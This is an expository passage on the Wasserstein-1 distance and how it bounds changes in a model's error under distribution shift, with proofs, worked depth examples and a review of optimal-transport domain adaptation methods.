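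The missing half follows from a more general duality theorem. Suppose a haulage company charges $f(u)$ to collect a unit of probability at $u$ and $h(v)$ to deliver it at $v$, and that moving the unit ourselves would cost $d(u,v)$. We hire the company only if it never charges more than this, so $f(u)+h(v) \le d(u,v)$ for every pair $(u,v)$. By the theorem, the highest income $\mathbb{E}_{\nu_S}[f] + \mathbb{E}_{\nu_T}[h]$ that the company can earn under this rule equals the cost of our cheapest plan.

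*Wasserstein Distances on Quantum Structures* (2025) notes that when the cost is a distance, the two price lists reduce to one 1-Lipschitz function. To see this, replace the collection price with

$$k(u) = \inf_v\,[d(u,v)-h(v)],$$

which is the highest price that the rule allows. It is 1-Lipschitz, because moving $u$ by some distance changes each expression in the brackets by at most that distance. It is at least $f(u)$, since $f$ obeyed the rule. Taking $v=u$ in the formula also gives $k(u) \le -h(u)$, so the company can raise its delivery price from $h$ to $-k$ without breaking the rule. Its income is now $\mathbb{E}_{\nu_S}[k] - \mathbb{E}_{\nu_T}[k]$, which is no lower than before, and $g=-k$ is the score in the dual formula.

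In the depth example, the score $g(x)=x$ is 1-Lipschitz. Its mean is the mean depth, which differs by 1.4 between target and source. The plan we found also has a transport cost of 1.4. The difference in means of a 1-Lipschitz score can't exceed the transport cost of any plan, so this score and this plan are both optimal. Anyone can check that such a pair is optimal without repeating the search that found it.

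For a single feature, the Wasserstein-1 distance is at least the difference in means, because $g(x)=x$ is one of the allowed scores. *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores* (2023) also proves this bound. The distance can be larger than the difference in means. For example, if every source search has depth 2 and the target searches are split evenly between depths 1 and 3, the means are equal, but the distance is 1 because all the probability has to move one level. The score $g(x)=|x-2|$ gives this distance.

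### Infinite cost and the first moment

The score $g(x)=x$ is only useful if the feature has a mean. The Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped with density $1/(\pi(1+x^2))$, has no mean because its tails are so heavy that the average distance from the centre is infinite.

Let the source put all its probability at 0 and let the target be this Cauchy distribution. There is only one coupling, since everything has to start at 0. The moves of length at most $M$ contribute

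$$\int_{-M}^{M} \frac{|x|}{\pi(1+x^2)}\,dx = \frac{1}{\pi}\ln(1+M^2)$$

to its cost. This is about 1.5 for $M=10$, 4.4 for $M=1{,}000$ and 8.8 for $M=1{,}000{,}000$. It grows slowly but has no limit, so every coupling (here, the only one) has infinite cost.

Computing the distance from data would not reveal the problem directly, because any two finite samples are a finite distance apart. Instead, the estimate would fail to converge as the samples grew.

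The usual repair is to require a finite first moment. A distribution $\nu$ has one if, for some fixed point $u_0$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{u\sim\nu}[d(u_0,u)] < \infty.$$

The choice of $u_0$ doesn't matter, because switching to another point changes the average by at most the distance between the two points. Some definitions, such as the one in *Non-negativity and zero isolation for generalized mixtures of densities* (2023), include this requirement from the start. If both distributions meet it, the triangle inequality gives, for every coupling,

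$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[d(u,v)] \le \mathbb{E}_{\nu_S}[d(u,u_0)] + \mathbb{E}_{\nu_T}[d(u_0,v)] < \infty.$$

Even the most wasteful plan then has a finite cost, and so does the best one.

Finite first moments for both distributions are sufficient but not necessary for the distance to be finite. If we shift a Cauchy distribution by 1, the distance between the original and the shifted copy is 1, because we can move every point by 1. The expected distance between points drawn independently from the two is infinite. If only one of the distributions has a finite first moment, though, the Wasserstein-1 distance is always infinite. If some transport plan moved points a finite distance on average, then by the triangle inequality the other distribution would also have a finite average distance to $u_0$, and so a finite first moment, which contradicts the assumption.

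### Bounded features and finite support

In machine learning, people rarely check directly that the first moment is finite. They rely on one of two stronger conditions, bounded features or finite support. These are easy to confuse because both make the distance finite.

Suppose that feature space $X$ is bounded. Its diameter is the largest distance between any two of its points, or more precisely the supremum of those distances:

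$$\operatorname{diam}(X) = \sup_{u,v\in X} d(u,v).$$

No move can be longer than the diameter, so every coupling moves mass an average distance of at most $\operatorname{diam}(X)$, and therefore $W_1 \le \operatorname{diam}(X)$. This holds for any number of points, even infinitely many. For example, the $W_1$ distance between two continuous distributions on the interval from 0 to 1 is at most 1.

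Finite support concerns the number of points that carry probability. If the set of possible examples is itself finite, any feature map on it is measurable, as with the written-out searches. A finite number of feature points also turns the search for the best coupling into a linear programme, the problem of minimizing a linear function subject to linear constraints:

$$\text{minimize } \sum_{u,v} d(u,v)\,\pi(u,v) \quad \text{subject to the row and column sums and } \pi(u,v)\ge 0.$$

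The depth example has two source depths with positive probability and three target depths, which gives six unknowns and five equations. One equation follows from the others because both distributions add up to 1, so two unknowns are free. We can take these to be the probability moved from depth 1 to depth 2 and the probability moved from depth 2 to depth 1. The transport cost does not depend on the first and rises by 2 per unit of the second.

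In general, $n$ source points and $m$ target points give $nm$ unknowns. The dual formula does not avoid this growth, because a score on $N$ points must satisfy a number of Lipschitz constraints proportional to $N^2$, as *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* points out.

The linear programme always has an optimal plan. Its feasible tables form a closed and bounded set in a finite-dimensional space, and the set isn't empty because it contains the independent plan. The transport cost is continuous on this set, so it has a minimum there. Optimal plans also exist for continuous distributions on Euclidean space, but proving this requires a compactness argument about sets of distributions.

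A discrete feature can have an infinite first moment. For example, a feature that takes the value $2^k$ with probability $2^{-k}$, for $k=1,2,3,\dots$, has mean $1+1+1+\cdots$, which diverges. If a feature takes only finitely many values, there is a largest distance between them, so its support is bounded and its first moment is finite.

Zhang and colleagues assume a bounded space as well as a finite support. Finite support already makes the distance between any two distributions finite, but in a bounded space the diameter also limits all of these distances, including those to target distributions that nobody has seen yet. Finite support alone gives no such limit. For $n=1,2,3,\dots$, the distribution that puts all its probability on the single point $n$ has the smallest possible support, but its distance from the distribution concentrated at 0 is $n$.

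A bounded subset of a finite-dimensional Euclidean space also becomes compact once we add its limit points. Every continuous function on a compact space is bounded and has a maximum, a fact used in many proofs in approximation theory. Adding the limit points leaves the distributions unchanged, since the new points have probability zero.

### Why the distance is finite for written-out searches

Zhang and colleagues argue that $W_1(\nu_S,\nu_T)$ is well defined and finite for their search traces. With a finite vocabulary and at most $T_{\max}$ tokens per text, only finitely many search trajectories are possible, so the twelve-coordinate feature map sends them to a finite set of points. The first moment of any distribution on this set is at most the distance from the origin to the farthest point. Both pushforwards therefore have finite first moments, and every coupling between them has a finite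 cost.

Zhang and colleagues also cite the boundedness of feature space at this step, although the finite image is enough to prove finiteness. They use the surrounding space elsewhere, for example in their analysis of network width. There they treat a model's risk as a function on a compact set of feature vectors, which includes points that no trajectory produces.

The argument covers almost anything a computer stores in records of limited size, as long as the features are finite numbers. Because it is so general, we can learn little from it about how large the distance is. Some of the twelve coordinates count things such as node references and operation signs, and a longer text can contain more of them. Zhang and colleagues state that the diameter of their feature space grows in proportion to $T_{\max}$, so their upper bound on $W_1$ grows at the same rate. For example, if every source search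 has 10 node references and every target search has 110, the unscaled distance is at least 100.

A few extreme examples can also dominate a finite distance. Suppose two datasets are identical except that one target trajectory in a thousand has 1,000 more node references than its source counterpart. If no other pairing of source and target trajectories has a smaller average distance, this adds $0.001 \times 1{,}000 = 1$ to the distance, as much as lengthening every search by one node reference. We can't distinguish these two cases from the distance alone.

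### Why it is a metric

On distributions with finite first moments, $W_1$ is a metric. It is nonnegative because distances are nonnegative, and it is symmetric because reversing a transport plan doesn't change the average distance that mass moves.

The triangle inequality follows from the dual formula. For a third distribution $\rho$ and any 1-Lipschitz $g$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\nu_T}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\nu_S}[g] = \big(\mathbb{E}_{\nu_T}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\rho}[g]\big) + \big(\mathbb{E}_{\rho}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\nu_S}[g]\big) \le W_1(\rho,\nu_T) + W_1(\nu_S,\rho).$$

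The right side doesn't depend on $g$, so taking the supremum on the left gives $W_1(\nu_S,\nu_T) \le W_1(\nu_S,\rho) + W_1(\rho,\nu_T)$.

The distance is zero exactly when the two feature distributions are identical. If they are identical, leaving all probability in place gives an average distance of zero. If the distance is zero and both supports are finite, an optimal plan has an average distance of zero. It therefore moves no probability between different points, so the source and target give every point the same probability.

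### Comparison with total variation

Total variation is also a transport cost, for a mover who charges the same for every trip. It equals the smallest probability, over all couplings, that $u$ and $v$ differ:

$$\mathrm{TV}(\nu_S,\nu_T) = \inf_{\pi\in\Pi(\nu_S,\nu_T)} \Pr_\pi(u \ne v).$$

Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, use this form to compare the two measures. On a finite set with smallest gap $d_{\min}$ and diameter $D$, any move between different points covers at least $d_{\min}$ and at most $D$. Averaging over a coupling and then taking the infimum gives

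$$d_{\min}\cdot\mathrm{TV}(\nu_S,\nu_T) \;\le\; W_1(\nu_S,\nu_T) \;\le\; D\cdot\mathrm{TV}(\nu_S,\nu_T).$$

In the depth example, the total variation is $\tfrac12(0.4+0.1+0.5)=0.5$. The smallest gap is 1 and the diameter is 3, so the Wasserstein-1 distance must lie between 0.5 and 1.5. It is 1.4, close to the upper limit, because the last plan in the table moves 0.5 of the probability, the least that any plan can move, over an average of 2.8 levels.

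The upper limit in *Drawing with Distance* (Jacobs, 2024) requires only the largest distance between a point in one support and a point in the other, which can be much smaller than the diameter of the surrounding space. If searches could reach depth 16, the diameter would be 15, and an upper limit based on the diameter would rise from 1.5 to 7.5 even though neither distribution had changed.

On a continuous space there is no smallest distance between distinct points, so $W_1$ can become tiny while the total variation stays large. *Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence* (2011) compares the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 with one that has $n$ ripples, given by the density $1+\sin(2\pi n x)$. Probability only has to move between each crest and the neighbouring trough, so $W_1$ is $1/(2\pi n)$, or about 0.0016 for 100 ripples. The total variation is $1/\pi \approx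 0.32$ for every $n$. A model that is wrong exactly where the density is above 1 has an error rate of 0.50 on the uniform distribution and 0.82 on the rippled one, even when $W_1$ is tiny.

On an unbounded space the upper limit disappears. Gibbs and Su cite an example by the mathematician Richard Dudley, in which a distribution puts probability $1-1/n$ at 0 and $1/n$ at the point $n$. Its total variation distance from a point mass at 0 is $1/n$, which goes to 0 as $n$ grows, but its Wasserstein-1 distance from that point mass is always $n \times 1/n = 1$. *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018) adds that without boundedness, a sequence of distributions can converge in a Wasserstein distance of one order but not in that of another.

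### Why order 1

The Wasserstein distance of order $p$ averages a power of the distance and then takes the root:

$$W_p(\nu_S,\nu_T) = \Big(\inf_{\pi\in\Pi(\nu_S,\nu_T)} \mathbb{E}_\pi[d(u,v)^p]\Big)^{1/p}.$$

Order 2 is the most common alternative. It has an explicit formula for normal distributions, and it often has a single optimal plan where order 1 has several. In the depth example, the plan that matches values in order has a mean squared distance of $0.3 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 9 + 0.4 \times 4 = 2.8$, while the plan that moves the least probability has 4.0. The first plan is therefore better under order 2, and $W_2 = \sqrt{2.8} \approx 1.67$.

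$W_2$ squares distances, which gives long moves more weight. If 1% of the probability moves 100 units and the rest stays where it is, $W_1$ is 1 but $W_2$ is 10. *GANs with Conditional Independence Graphs* (2020) proves the corresponding upper bound for order $p$, which is $W_2 \le D\sqrt{\mathrm{TV}}$ when $p = 2$. Because of the square root, a small fraction of unusual examples can produce a large value. This may be useful for finding rare extremes, but it makes $W_2$ a poor measure of how far a typical example has moved.

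The Wasserstein-2 distance also needs a stronger condition, a finite second moment. A feature with density $2/x^3$ for $x \ge 1$ has a mean of 2, so its Wasserstein-1 distance from a point mass at 0 is 2. Its second moment is infinite, so its Wasserstein-2 distance from the same point mass is infinite.

The main reason for using order 1, however, is duality. $W_1$ is exactly the largest change in the mean of a 1-Lipschitz function between the two distributions, which is what we need to bound a change in risk. Since $W_1 \le W_2$, the bound would also hold with $W_2$, but in the depth example it would limit the change in the mean to 1.67 instead of 1.4.

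## How the distance bounds the change in error

By Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, the mean of a 1-Lipschitz score differs between two distributions by at most their Wasserstein-1 distance. Suppose a model's risk depends only on an example's features and changes by at most $K$ per unit of feature distance. The risk divided by $K$ is then a 1-Lipschitz score, so moving from source to target can change the error by at most $K$ times the distance. In practice the risk also depends on things that the features leave out, which adds a second term. Zhang and colleagues prove that

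$$|R_{\mu_T}(f) - R_{\mu_S}(f)| \le K\,W_1(\nu_S,\nu_T) + 2\varepsilon,$$

where $\nu_S$ and $\nu_T$ are the source and target pushforwards and $\varepsilon$ is the sufficiency residual.

### The sufficiency residual

The bound assumes that some function $r$ on feature space, with values between 0 and 1, has an average close to the model's risk under both distributions:

$$\big|R_\mu(f) - \mathbb{E}_{u\sim\Phi_\#\mu}[r(u)]\big| \le \varepsilon \qquad \text{for } \mu=\mu_S \text{ and } \mu=\mu_T.$$

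We can think of $r(u)$ as the model's error rate on examples with features $u$. For a single distribution, we can always satisfy the assumption with $\varepsilon = 0$ by setting $r(u)$ to the average loss on examples with features $u$. The assumption is restrictive only because the same $r$ has to work for both the source and the target.

For example, the twelve search features leave out the numbers in the puzzle. Some numbers may make a puzzle harder for the model without changing the shape of the reference search. If the target contains more of these puzzles, its risk is higher than the average of $r$, and $\varepsilon$ must be at least as large as the difference. The assumption only concerns averages, so $\varepsilon$ can be small even when $r$ is inaccurate for particular kinds of problems, because overestimates for some can cancel underestimates for others.

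### Proof of the bound

Let $K$ be the Lipschitz constant of $r$, which is the largest value of $|r(u)-r(v)|/d(u,v)$ over all pairs of different points. Write $\bar r_S$ and $\bar r_T$ for the averages of $r$ under $\nu_S$ and $\nu_T$. Adding and subtracting these averages splits the change in risk into three parts:

$$R_{\mu_T}(f)-R_{\mu_S}(f) = \big(R_{\mu_T}(f)-\bar r_T\big) + \big(\bar r_T-\bar r_S\big) + \big(\bar r_S-R_{\mu_S}(f)\big).$$

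The first and last parts are the errors from replacing the true risk with the average of $r$ on the target and on the source. We assumed that each is at most $\varepsilon$ in absolute value, which gives the $2\varepsilon$.

The middle part depends only on the feature distributions. If $K=0$, then $r$ is constant and this part is zero. Otherwise $g=r/K$ is 1-Lipschitz, and duality gives

$$\bar r_T-\bar r_S = K\big(\mathbb{E}_{\nu_T}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\nu_S}[g]\big) \le K\,W_1(\nu_S,\nu_T).$$

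Applying the same argument to $-g$ gives the same limit on a fall in $\bar r$. The triangle inequality then combines the three parts into the bound.

The factor of 2 is necessary. In one version of the four-trajectory example, all of trajectory a's probability moves to trajectory b. Both have depth 1, so the distance is zero, but the error rate rises from 0.2 to 0.6. Any $r$ has the same average under both distributions, so it must differ from at least one of the two risks by at least 0.2. Setting $r=0.4$ everywhere gives a difference of exactly 0.2 from both. The bound is then $0 + 2\times 0.2 = 0.4$, which equals the change in error rate.

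The same construction works for any shift. If $r$ is a constant halfway between the two risks, then $K=0$ and we can set $\varepsilon$ to half the change, so the bound equals the change itself. This choice of $r$ is useless in practice because we need the target risk to compute it. The bound is informative only if we have independent reason to believe that $\varepsilon$ is small for an $r$ with a moderate $K$.

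### The bound in the depth example

In the original four-trajectory example, the pushforwards over depths 1, 2 and 4 were (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), and the distance between them was 1.4. Suppose that depth fully determines the model's risk, so that $\varepsilon=0$, and that the risk is 0.1 at depth 1, 0.3 at depth 2 and 0.9 at depth 4. The risk rises by 0.2 per level between depths 1 and 2 and by 0.3 per level between depths 2 and 4, so $K=0.3$.

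The source risk is $0.6\times0.1+0.4\times0.3=0.18$, and the target risk is $0.2\times0.1+0.3\times0.3+0.5\times0.9=0.56$. The gap is 0.38, just below the bound of $0.3\times1.4=0.42$. The plan that matches the two distributions in order shows where the difference of 0.04 comes from:

| Move | Probability | Contribution to the gap | Contribution to the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
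| 1 to 2 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 1 to 4 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 2 to 4 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| **Total** | **1** | **0.38** | **0.42** |

The bound treats every move as if the risk rose at its steepest rate, which is only true between depths 2 and 4.

The same shift can affect other models very differently. If the risk is 0.2 at every depth, the error doesn't change. If the risk is 0.9, 0.6 and 0 at the three depths, $K$ is again 0.3, but the error falls from 0.78 to 0.36. This improvement of 0.42 is the largest change the bound allows. So the distance limits how much the error can change, but it doesn't predict the size or direction of the change.

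### Older bounds from domain adaptation

Domain adaptation uses labelled source data to train a model for a target with few or no labels. In *Optimal Transport for Domain Adaptation*, Courty, Flamary and colleagues (2015) assume that an unknown transformation turned the source inputs into the target inputs and left their labels unchanged. A new camera might have this effect on photographs. They estimate the transformation with an optimal transport plan, use the plan to move the labelled source examples, and train a classifier on the moved examples. Their transport cost is the squared Euclidean distance, so they use $W_2$ rather than $W_1$.

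The method worked well in experiments but, as Redko, Habrard and Sebban (2016) note in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation with Optimal Transport*, it had no theoretical guarantee. They supplied a bound of the form

$$\text{target error} \le \text{source error} + W_1 + \lambda,$$

plus a term for sampling noise. Here $\lambda$ is the best joint error, the smallest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in the allowed class achieves.

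In *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation*, Shen, Qu and colleagues (2017) prove a similar result with an explicit Lipschitz constant. Each classifier $h$ they allow is $K$-Lipschitz and gives every example a score between 0 and 1. Over a distribution $\mu$, let $e_\mu(h)$ be the mean absolute difference between the score and the true label, and $e_\mu(h,h')$ the mean absolute difference between the scores of two classifiers. Because $h$ and $h'$ each change by at most $K$ per unit of distance, $|h-h'|$ changes by at most $2K$ per unit, so by duality $e_\mu(h,h')$ differs between source and target by at most $2K\,W_1$.

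Now let $h^*$ be the classifier that achieves the best joint error. Writing $S$ and $T$ for the two distributions,

$$\begin{aligned} e_T(h) &\le e_T(h^*) + e_T(h,h^*) \\ &\le e_T(h^*) + e_S(h,h^*) + 2K\,W_1 \\ &\le e_T(h^*) + e_S(h) + e_S(h^*) + 2K\,W_1 \\ &= e_S(h) + 2K\,W_1 + \lambda. \end{aligned}$$

The first and third lines use the triangle inequality, and the second uses the result about pairs of classifiers. The proof compares the source labels and the target labels separately with $h^*$, never directly with each other.

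Shen and colleagues assume that source and target share one labelling rule, but the proof works without this assumption because $\lambda$ accounts for any disagreement between the source and target labels. Suppose the inputs stay the same and every label flips. For each input, the errors of any score on the original and flipped labels add up to 1, so $\lambda=1$. For a model with no source error, the bound on the target error is then $0+0+1=1$, which is uninformative because the error can never exceed 1.

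In Zhang and colleagues' bound, $\varepsilon$ takes the place of $\lambda$. Their bound applies to one fixed model and limits both rises and falls in its error, while $\lambda$ is defined for a whole class of classifiers and appears in a bound that gives only an upper limit. A larger $K$ can reduce $\lambda$ by allowing more classifiers, but it also increases the distance term. Measuring either $\lambda$ or $\varepsilon$ directly requires target labels.

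The error in Shen and colleagues' theorem also differs from the error rate, because it is the average absolute difference between the score and the true label. A positive example with a score of 0.6 has an error of 0.4, although rounding the score would give the right label. If all true labels are 0 or 1, a score that rounds to the wrong label is off by at least 0.5, so the error rate is at most twice the error in the theorem.

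Redko and colleagues avoid the constant $K$ by measuring distance with a kernel. They represent each example $x$ by a vector $\varphi(x)$, where the kernel is the inner product of two of these vectors, and assume that the loss is a linear function of $\varphi(x)$ with norm at most 1. Their proof first bounds the change in error by the distance between the mean vectors of source and target, then shows that this distance is at most $W_1$. The distance between the mean vectors is the maximum mean discrepancy, so the proof also gives a bound in terms of maximum mean discrepancy that is at least as tight.

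They also argue that bounds with $W_1$ are tighter than bounds with total variation, because $W_1$ is at most the diameter times the total variation, but whether they are tighter depends on the diameter and the model. In the depth example, the $W_1$ bound limits the change in error to 0.42, while total variation limits it to 0.5. If the model's risk instead jumped from 0.1 to 0.9 between depths 1 and 2 and stayed there, $K$ would be 0.8 and $K\,W_1$ would be 1.12. That bound would be uninformative because no error rate can change by more than 1, but total variation would still limit the change to 0.5.

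### Training features to shrink the distance

If the target error is at most the source error plus a multiple of $W_1$ plus $\lambda$, one way to try to lower it is to train a feature map that makes the source error and $W_1$ both small. Shen and colleagues do this with three neural networks. A feature extractor turns inputs into features, a classifier predicts labels from the features, and a critic assigns each feature vector a score. The critic estimates $W_1$ through the dual formula by maximizing its mean score on source features minus its mean score on target features.

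The dual formula requires the critic to be 1-Lipschitz. Shen and colleagues encourage this with a penalty $(\|\nabla w\|-1)^2$, where $\nabla w$ is the gradient of the critic's score $w$. They apply the penalty at source features, target features and random points on the lines between them. For each batch of 32 source and 32 unlabeled target examples, they update the critic five times. They then update the classifier to reduce the source loss, and the extractor to reduce both the source loss and the critic's estimate of $W_1$.

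They tested the method on Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances, where the model had to predict whether a review was positive. Training on one product type and testing on another gave twelve tasks. Average accuracy rose from 77.84% with source training alone to 82.43% with the method. A simpler method, matching the covariances of the features, reached 82.16%, and minimizing the maximum mean discrepancy reached 81.22%. On twelve image tasks with ten kinds of object, the average rose from 85.44% to 92.74%, compared with 92.03% for maximum mean discrepancy.

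Aligning the features helped a lot on these tasks, but the choice of distance mattered much less. Shen and colleagues searched over settings for every method and reported the best result of each. People without target labels to guide their choice of settings may find those results hard to match. The experiments also don't test the bound, because Shen and colleagues didn't estimate $K$ or $\lambda$.

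The scale of learned features is arbitrary, so training can also reduce $W_1$ by shrinking all the features and enlarging the classifier's weights to match. This doesn't improve the bound, and penalizing large classifier weights discourages it.

### Perfect alignment with the wrong labels

Making the distance smaller can also make $\lambda$ larger. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao et al., 2019) gives a counterexample in which the source and target features have identical distributions, but every classifier's source and target errors add up to 1. We can build such a case on the number line.

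Let the source inputs be uniform between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −0.5 and label 0 below. Let the target inputs be uniform between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1.5 and label 0 above. A classifier on the original inputs that predicts 1 exactly when the input lies between −0.5 and 1.5 makes no errors on either distribution.

Another feature map adds 1 to source inputs and subtracts 1 from target inputs. Both feature distributions are then uniform between 0 and 1, so $W_1=0$. But source examples have label 1 when the feature is above 0.5, and target examples have label 1 when it is below 0.5. The labels are therefore opposite at every feature value, so a classifier with no errors on the source gets every target example wrong.

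The inputs had no concept shift, since one rule fits all of them. The feature map created the conflict by sending inputs with different labels to the same value. For example, it sent the inputs −0.25 and 1.75 to 0.75. This raised $\lambda$ from 0 to 1. The error changed from 0 to 1 at zero distance, so $\varepsilon$ in Zhang and colleagues' bound must be at least 0.5.

The training objective can't rule out this feature map, because a classifier can fit the source perfectly and the critic measures no difference between the feature distributions. A better map keeps the source features as they are and sends each target input $x$ to $2-x$ instead of $x-1$. The target features are still uniform between 0 and 1, but their labels now agree with the source. Both maps give the same source loss and the same distance, so we need target labels to tell them apart.

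This example also shows why it's hard to check whether features have lost information. The bad map is invertible on source inputs alone and on target inputs alone. Information is lost only when we combine the two, because the feature no longer reveals which distribution an example came from. *On Label Shift in Domain Adaptation via Wasserstein Distance* (Le, Do and colleagues, 2021) reports that Johansson and colleagues (2019) addressed this problem by deriving an upper bound on the error that directly accounts for the information that non-invertible maps lose.

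### When the classes have different frequencies

Perfect alignment also causes errors when the class proportions differ between source and target. Suppose half of the source examples are positive, but 90% of the target examples are. If the feature distributions are identical, a classifier predicts "positive" equally often on both. A classifier that is perfect on the source therefore predicts "positive" for half of the target examples, so it must misclassify at least 40% of them.

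Le and colleagues prove a more general version. They consider all maps that turn the target distribution into the source distribution, and they compare the label of each target example with the label of the source example that it maps to. Their label shift is the smallest average difference in labels that any such map achieves. This is broader than the usual meaning of label shift, which requires the inputs within each class to keep the same distribution. Rearranging their theorem gives

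$$\text{target loss} \ge \text{label shift} - \text{source loss} - \text{distance between the features}.$$

If training makes the last two terms small, the target loss is at least about as large as the label shift.

Alignment can be unsafe even when the class frequencies are equal. In the number-line example, half of the examples in each distribution are positive, and Le and colleagues' label shift is zero because mapping each target input $x$ to $1-x$ matches all the labels. Their theorem therefore allows a target loss of zero, even though the bad feature map produces a target error of 1.

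### The Lipschitz constant is hard to know

Even when the labels don't conflict, we need a value of $K$ to use the bound. $K$ depends on the model's risk at target features, including those that the source never produces. In the depth example, the source contains only depths 1 and 2, where the risk rises by 0.2 per level. Estimating $K$ from source data would therefore give 0.2 and bound the change by $0.2\times1.4=0.28$. The actual change is 0.38, which exceeds this bound because the risk rises faster beyond depth 2, where the source has no examples.

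$K$ can also be infinite or very large. At a classifier's decision boundary, the loss may jump from 0 to 1 over an arbitrarily small distance. The function $r$ can be smoother than the loss because it averages over all examples with the same features, but this helps only if the features discard enough information about the examples. With finitely many feature points, $K is finite$, but two points at a distance of 0.01 with risks of 0 and 1 make $K$ at least 100.

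Shen and colleagues argue that the assumption of a finite $K$ is mild, because the linear maps and common activation functions in a neural network are all Lipschitz. They add that training usually penalizes large weights, so $K$ won't be too large. This is stronger support for $K$ being finite than for it being small enough to give a useful bound. The constants of successive layers multiply, so a network of ten layers that each at most double distances could have a $K$ as high as 1,024. The true value may be far lower, but their argument doesn't establish that.

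We can avoid $K$ by defining the distance between two feature vectors as the largest difference in output that any allowed classifier produces between them, as Le and colleagues do in their theorem. Every allowed classifier is then 1-Lipschitz by definition. But if the class is rich enough to separate any two points completely, all distinct points are equally far apart, and $W_1$ becomes a multiple of total variation, which ignores how far the features move.

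Zhang and colleagues use further assumptions to derive how $K$ should grow for different kinds of Transformers. They leave a direct test of the product $K\,W_1$ to future work.

### Including labels in the transport

Most of these failures come from matching examples with different labels, so one response is to include labels in the transport. Redko and colleagues warn that minimizing $W_1$ alone could send a positive and a negative source example to the same target point, or positive source examples to negative target examples. They recommend penalizing transport plans that send source examples of different classes to the same target example, as Courty and colleagues had already done.

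This penalty uses only source labels, so it can keep the classes apart without preventing them from being swapped. On the number line, the plan with the lowest squared cost moves every source input 2 units to the right. This plan keeps the two classes completely separate, so the penalty has nothing to correct, but it sends every positive source example to a negative target example.

*Joint distribution optimal transportation for domain adaptation* (Courty, Habrard and colleagues, 2017) transports features and labels together. The method has no target labels, so it uses the classifier's predictions instead and optimizes the classifier and the transport plan at the same time. The paper shows that this minimizes a bound on the target error. But predicted labels contain no new evidence about the true ones. In the number-line example, a classifier that gets every target label wrong still matches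 every source label that the 2-unit plan brings over.

True target labels remove this problem, because we can add the label to the features as another coordinate, so that a change of label also counts as distance. If changing a label counts as moving one unit, the distance between the badly aligned distributions on the number line rises from 0 to 0.5, because the optimal plan moves each example half a unit on average to a place where its label is correct. For a classifier that uses only the features, the loss is a function of the features and the label, so $\varepsilon=0$. But anyone with enough target labels to estimate this joint distance can measure the target error directly, so the distance is more useful for explaining what changed than for bounding the error.

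A few target labels can still help with training. Redko and colleagues consider a classifier that minimizes a weighted average of its errors on labelled source and target examples, with weight $\alpha$ on the target error. Their bound multiplies $W_1$ and $\lambda$ by $2(1-\alpha)$. More weight on the target therefore reduces the effect of the shift but increases the sampling error when target labels are scarce.

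More recently, *KD²M* (Montesuma, 2025) adapts the bound of Redko and colleagues to knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to imitate a large "teacher". It compares the distributions of student and teacher features on the same images. For a fixed classifier on top of the features, the difference in risk is at most $W_2$, which is at most the root mean squared distance between the two networks' features for the same image. The second inequality holds because pairing each image with itself is one possible transport plan. Since $W_1 \le W_2$, this bound is no tighter than one with $W_1$ under the same assumptions. But pairing each image with itself guarantees that the labels match, and this pairing is impossible when the source and target contain different examples.

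Montesuma also tests two distances that use labels. One computes a separate $W_2$ for each class and combines them, and the other adds a cost for differences in labels to the squared feature distance. On three image datasets, a student trained alone averaged 78.29% accuracy and the teacher averaged 81.20%. Students trained to match the teacher's features averaged 80.51% with plain $W_2$, and 80.69% and 80.55% with the two distances that use labels. Labels added little, probably because the student and teacher saw the same images, so features were unlikely to be matched to the wrong classes.

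### Good transfer at a large distance

The opposite kind of failure is a large distance with no loss of accuracy. Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, point out that many models work well on targets that differ considerably from their training data, while bounds based on a distance between distributions rarely guarantee high target accuracy. They replace the small distance with three conditions on the feature map:

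- It keeps the information needed to classify the source as well as possible, with a gap (the margin) between the classes.
- It places every target example near some source example, at less than half the margin.
- Source and target examples that it places within half the margin of each other have the same best label.

If the feature map meets these conditions, a classifier that predicts the majority label among the nearest source examples should approach the best possible target accuracy as the source sample grows.

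None of the conditions requires the features to be equally common in source and target. Suppose all negative examples have feature value 0 and all positive examples have feature value 10. In the source 99% are negative, and in the target 99% are positive. The distance is $0.98\times10=9.8$, but every target example coincides with source examples of the correct class, so a nearest-neighbour classifier makes no errors given enough source data. A classifier whose score rises from 0 to 1 between the two values has $K$ of at least 0.1, so Shen and colleagues' term $2K\,W_1$ is at least 1.96. This exceeds the largest possible error rate, so their bound is uninformative. Zhang and colleagues' bound is better in principle, because the model's risk is 0 at both points, so the constant of the risk function is 0 and the bound correctly allows no change. But we can only know that the constant is 0 if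 we know that the model is right about both classes.

The condition on nearby labels also rules out the bad map on the number line, where source and target examples with the same feature have opposite labels. The hard part is finding a map that meets all three conditions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues illustrate this with points in a plane, where the feature is either the horizontal or the vertical coordinate. In one case, only one coordinate separates the source classes, so source data are enough to choose it. In another, both coordinates separate the source classes, but only one places the target examples near source examples, so unlabelled target data are enough to choose it. In the last case, both coordinates separate the source classes and place the target examples near source examples, but they imply different target labels, so the only way to choose is to label some target examples.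 A few labels are enough because there are only two candidates.

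## Estimating the distance from samples

The error bound uses the distance between two distributions, but we only have samples from them. The usual estimate is the exact Wasserstein-1 distance between the two samples, with each sample treated as a distribution that puts equal weight on every example. We write this estimate as $\widehat W_1$ and the true distance as $W_1(\nu_S,\nu_T)$.

### The procedure

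1. Draw $N$ examples from the source and $N$ from the target.
2. Apply the feature map to each example.
3. Standardise each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, with both computed on the pooled data.
4. Compute the matrix of distances $M_{ij}=\|u_i-v_j\|$ between every source point $u_i$ and every target point $v_j$.
5. Solve the linear programme for the cheapest transport plan, with weight $1/N$ on each point.
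6. Repeat with new samples, and report the mean and standard deviation of the results.
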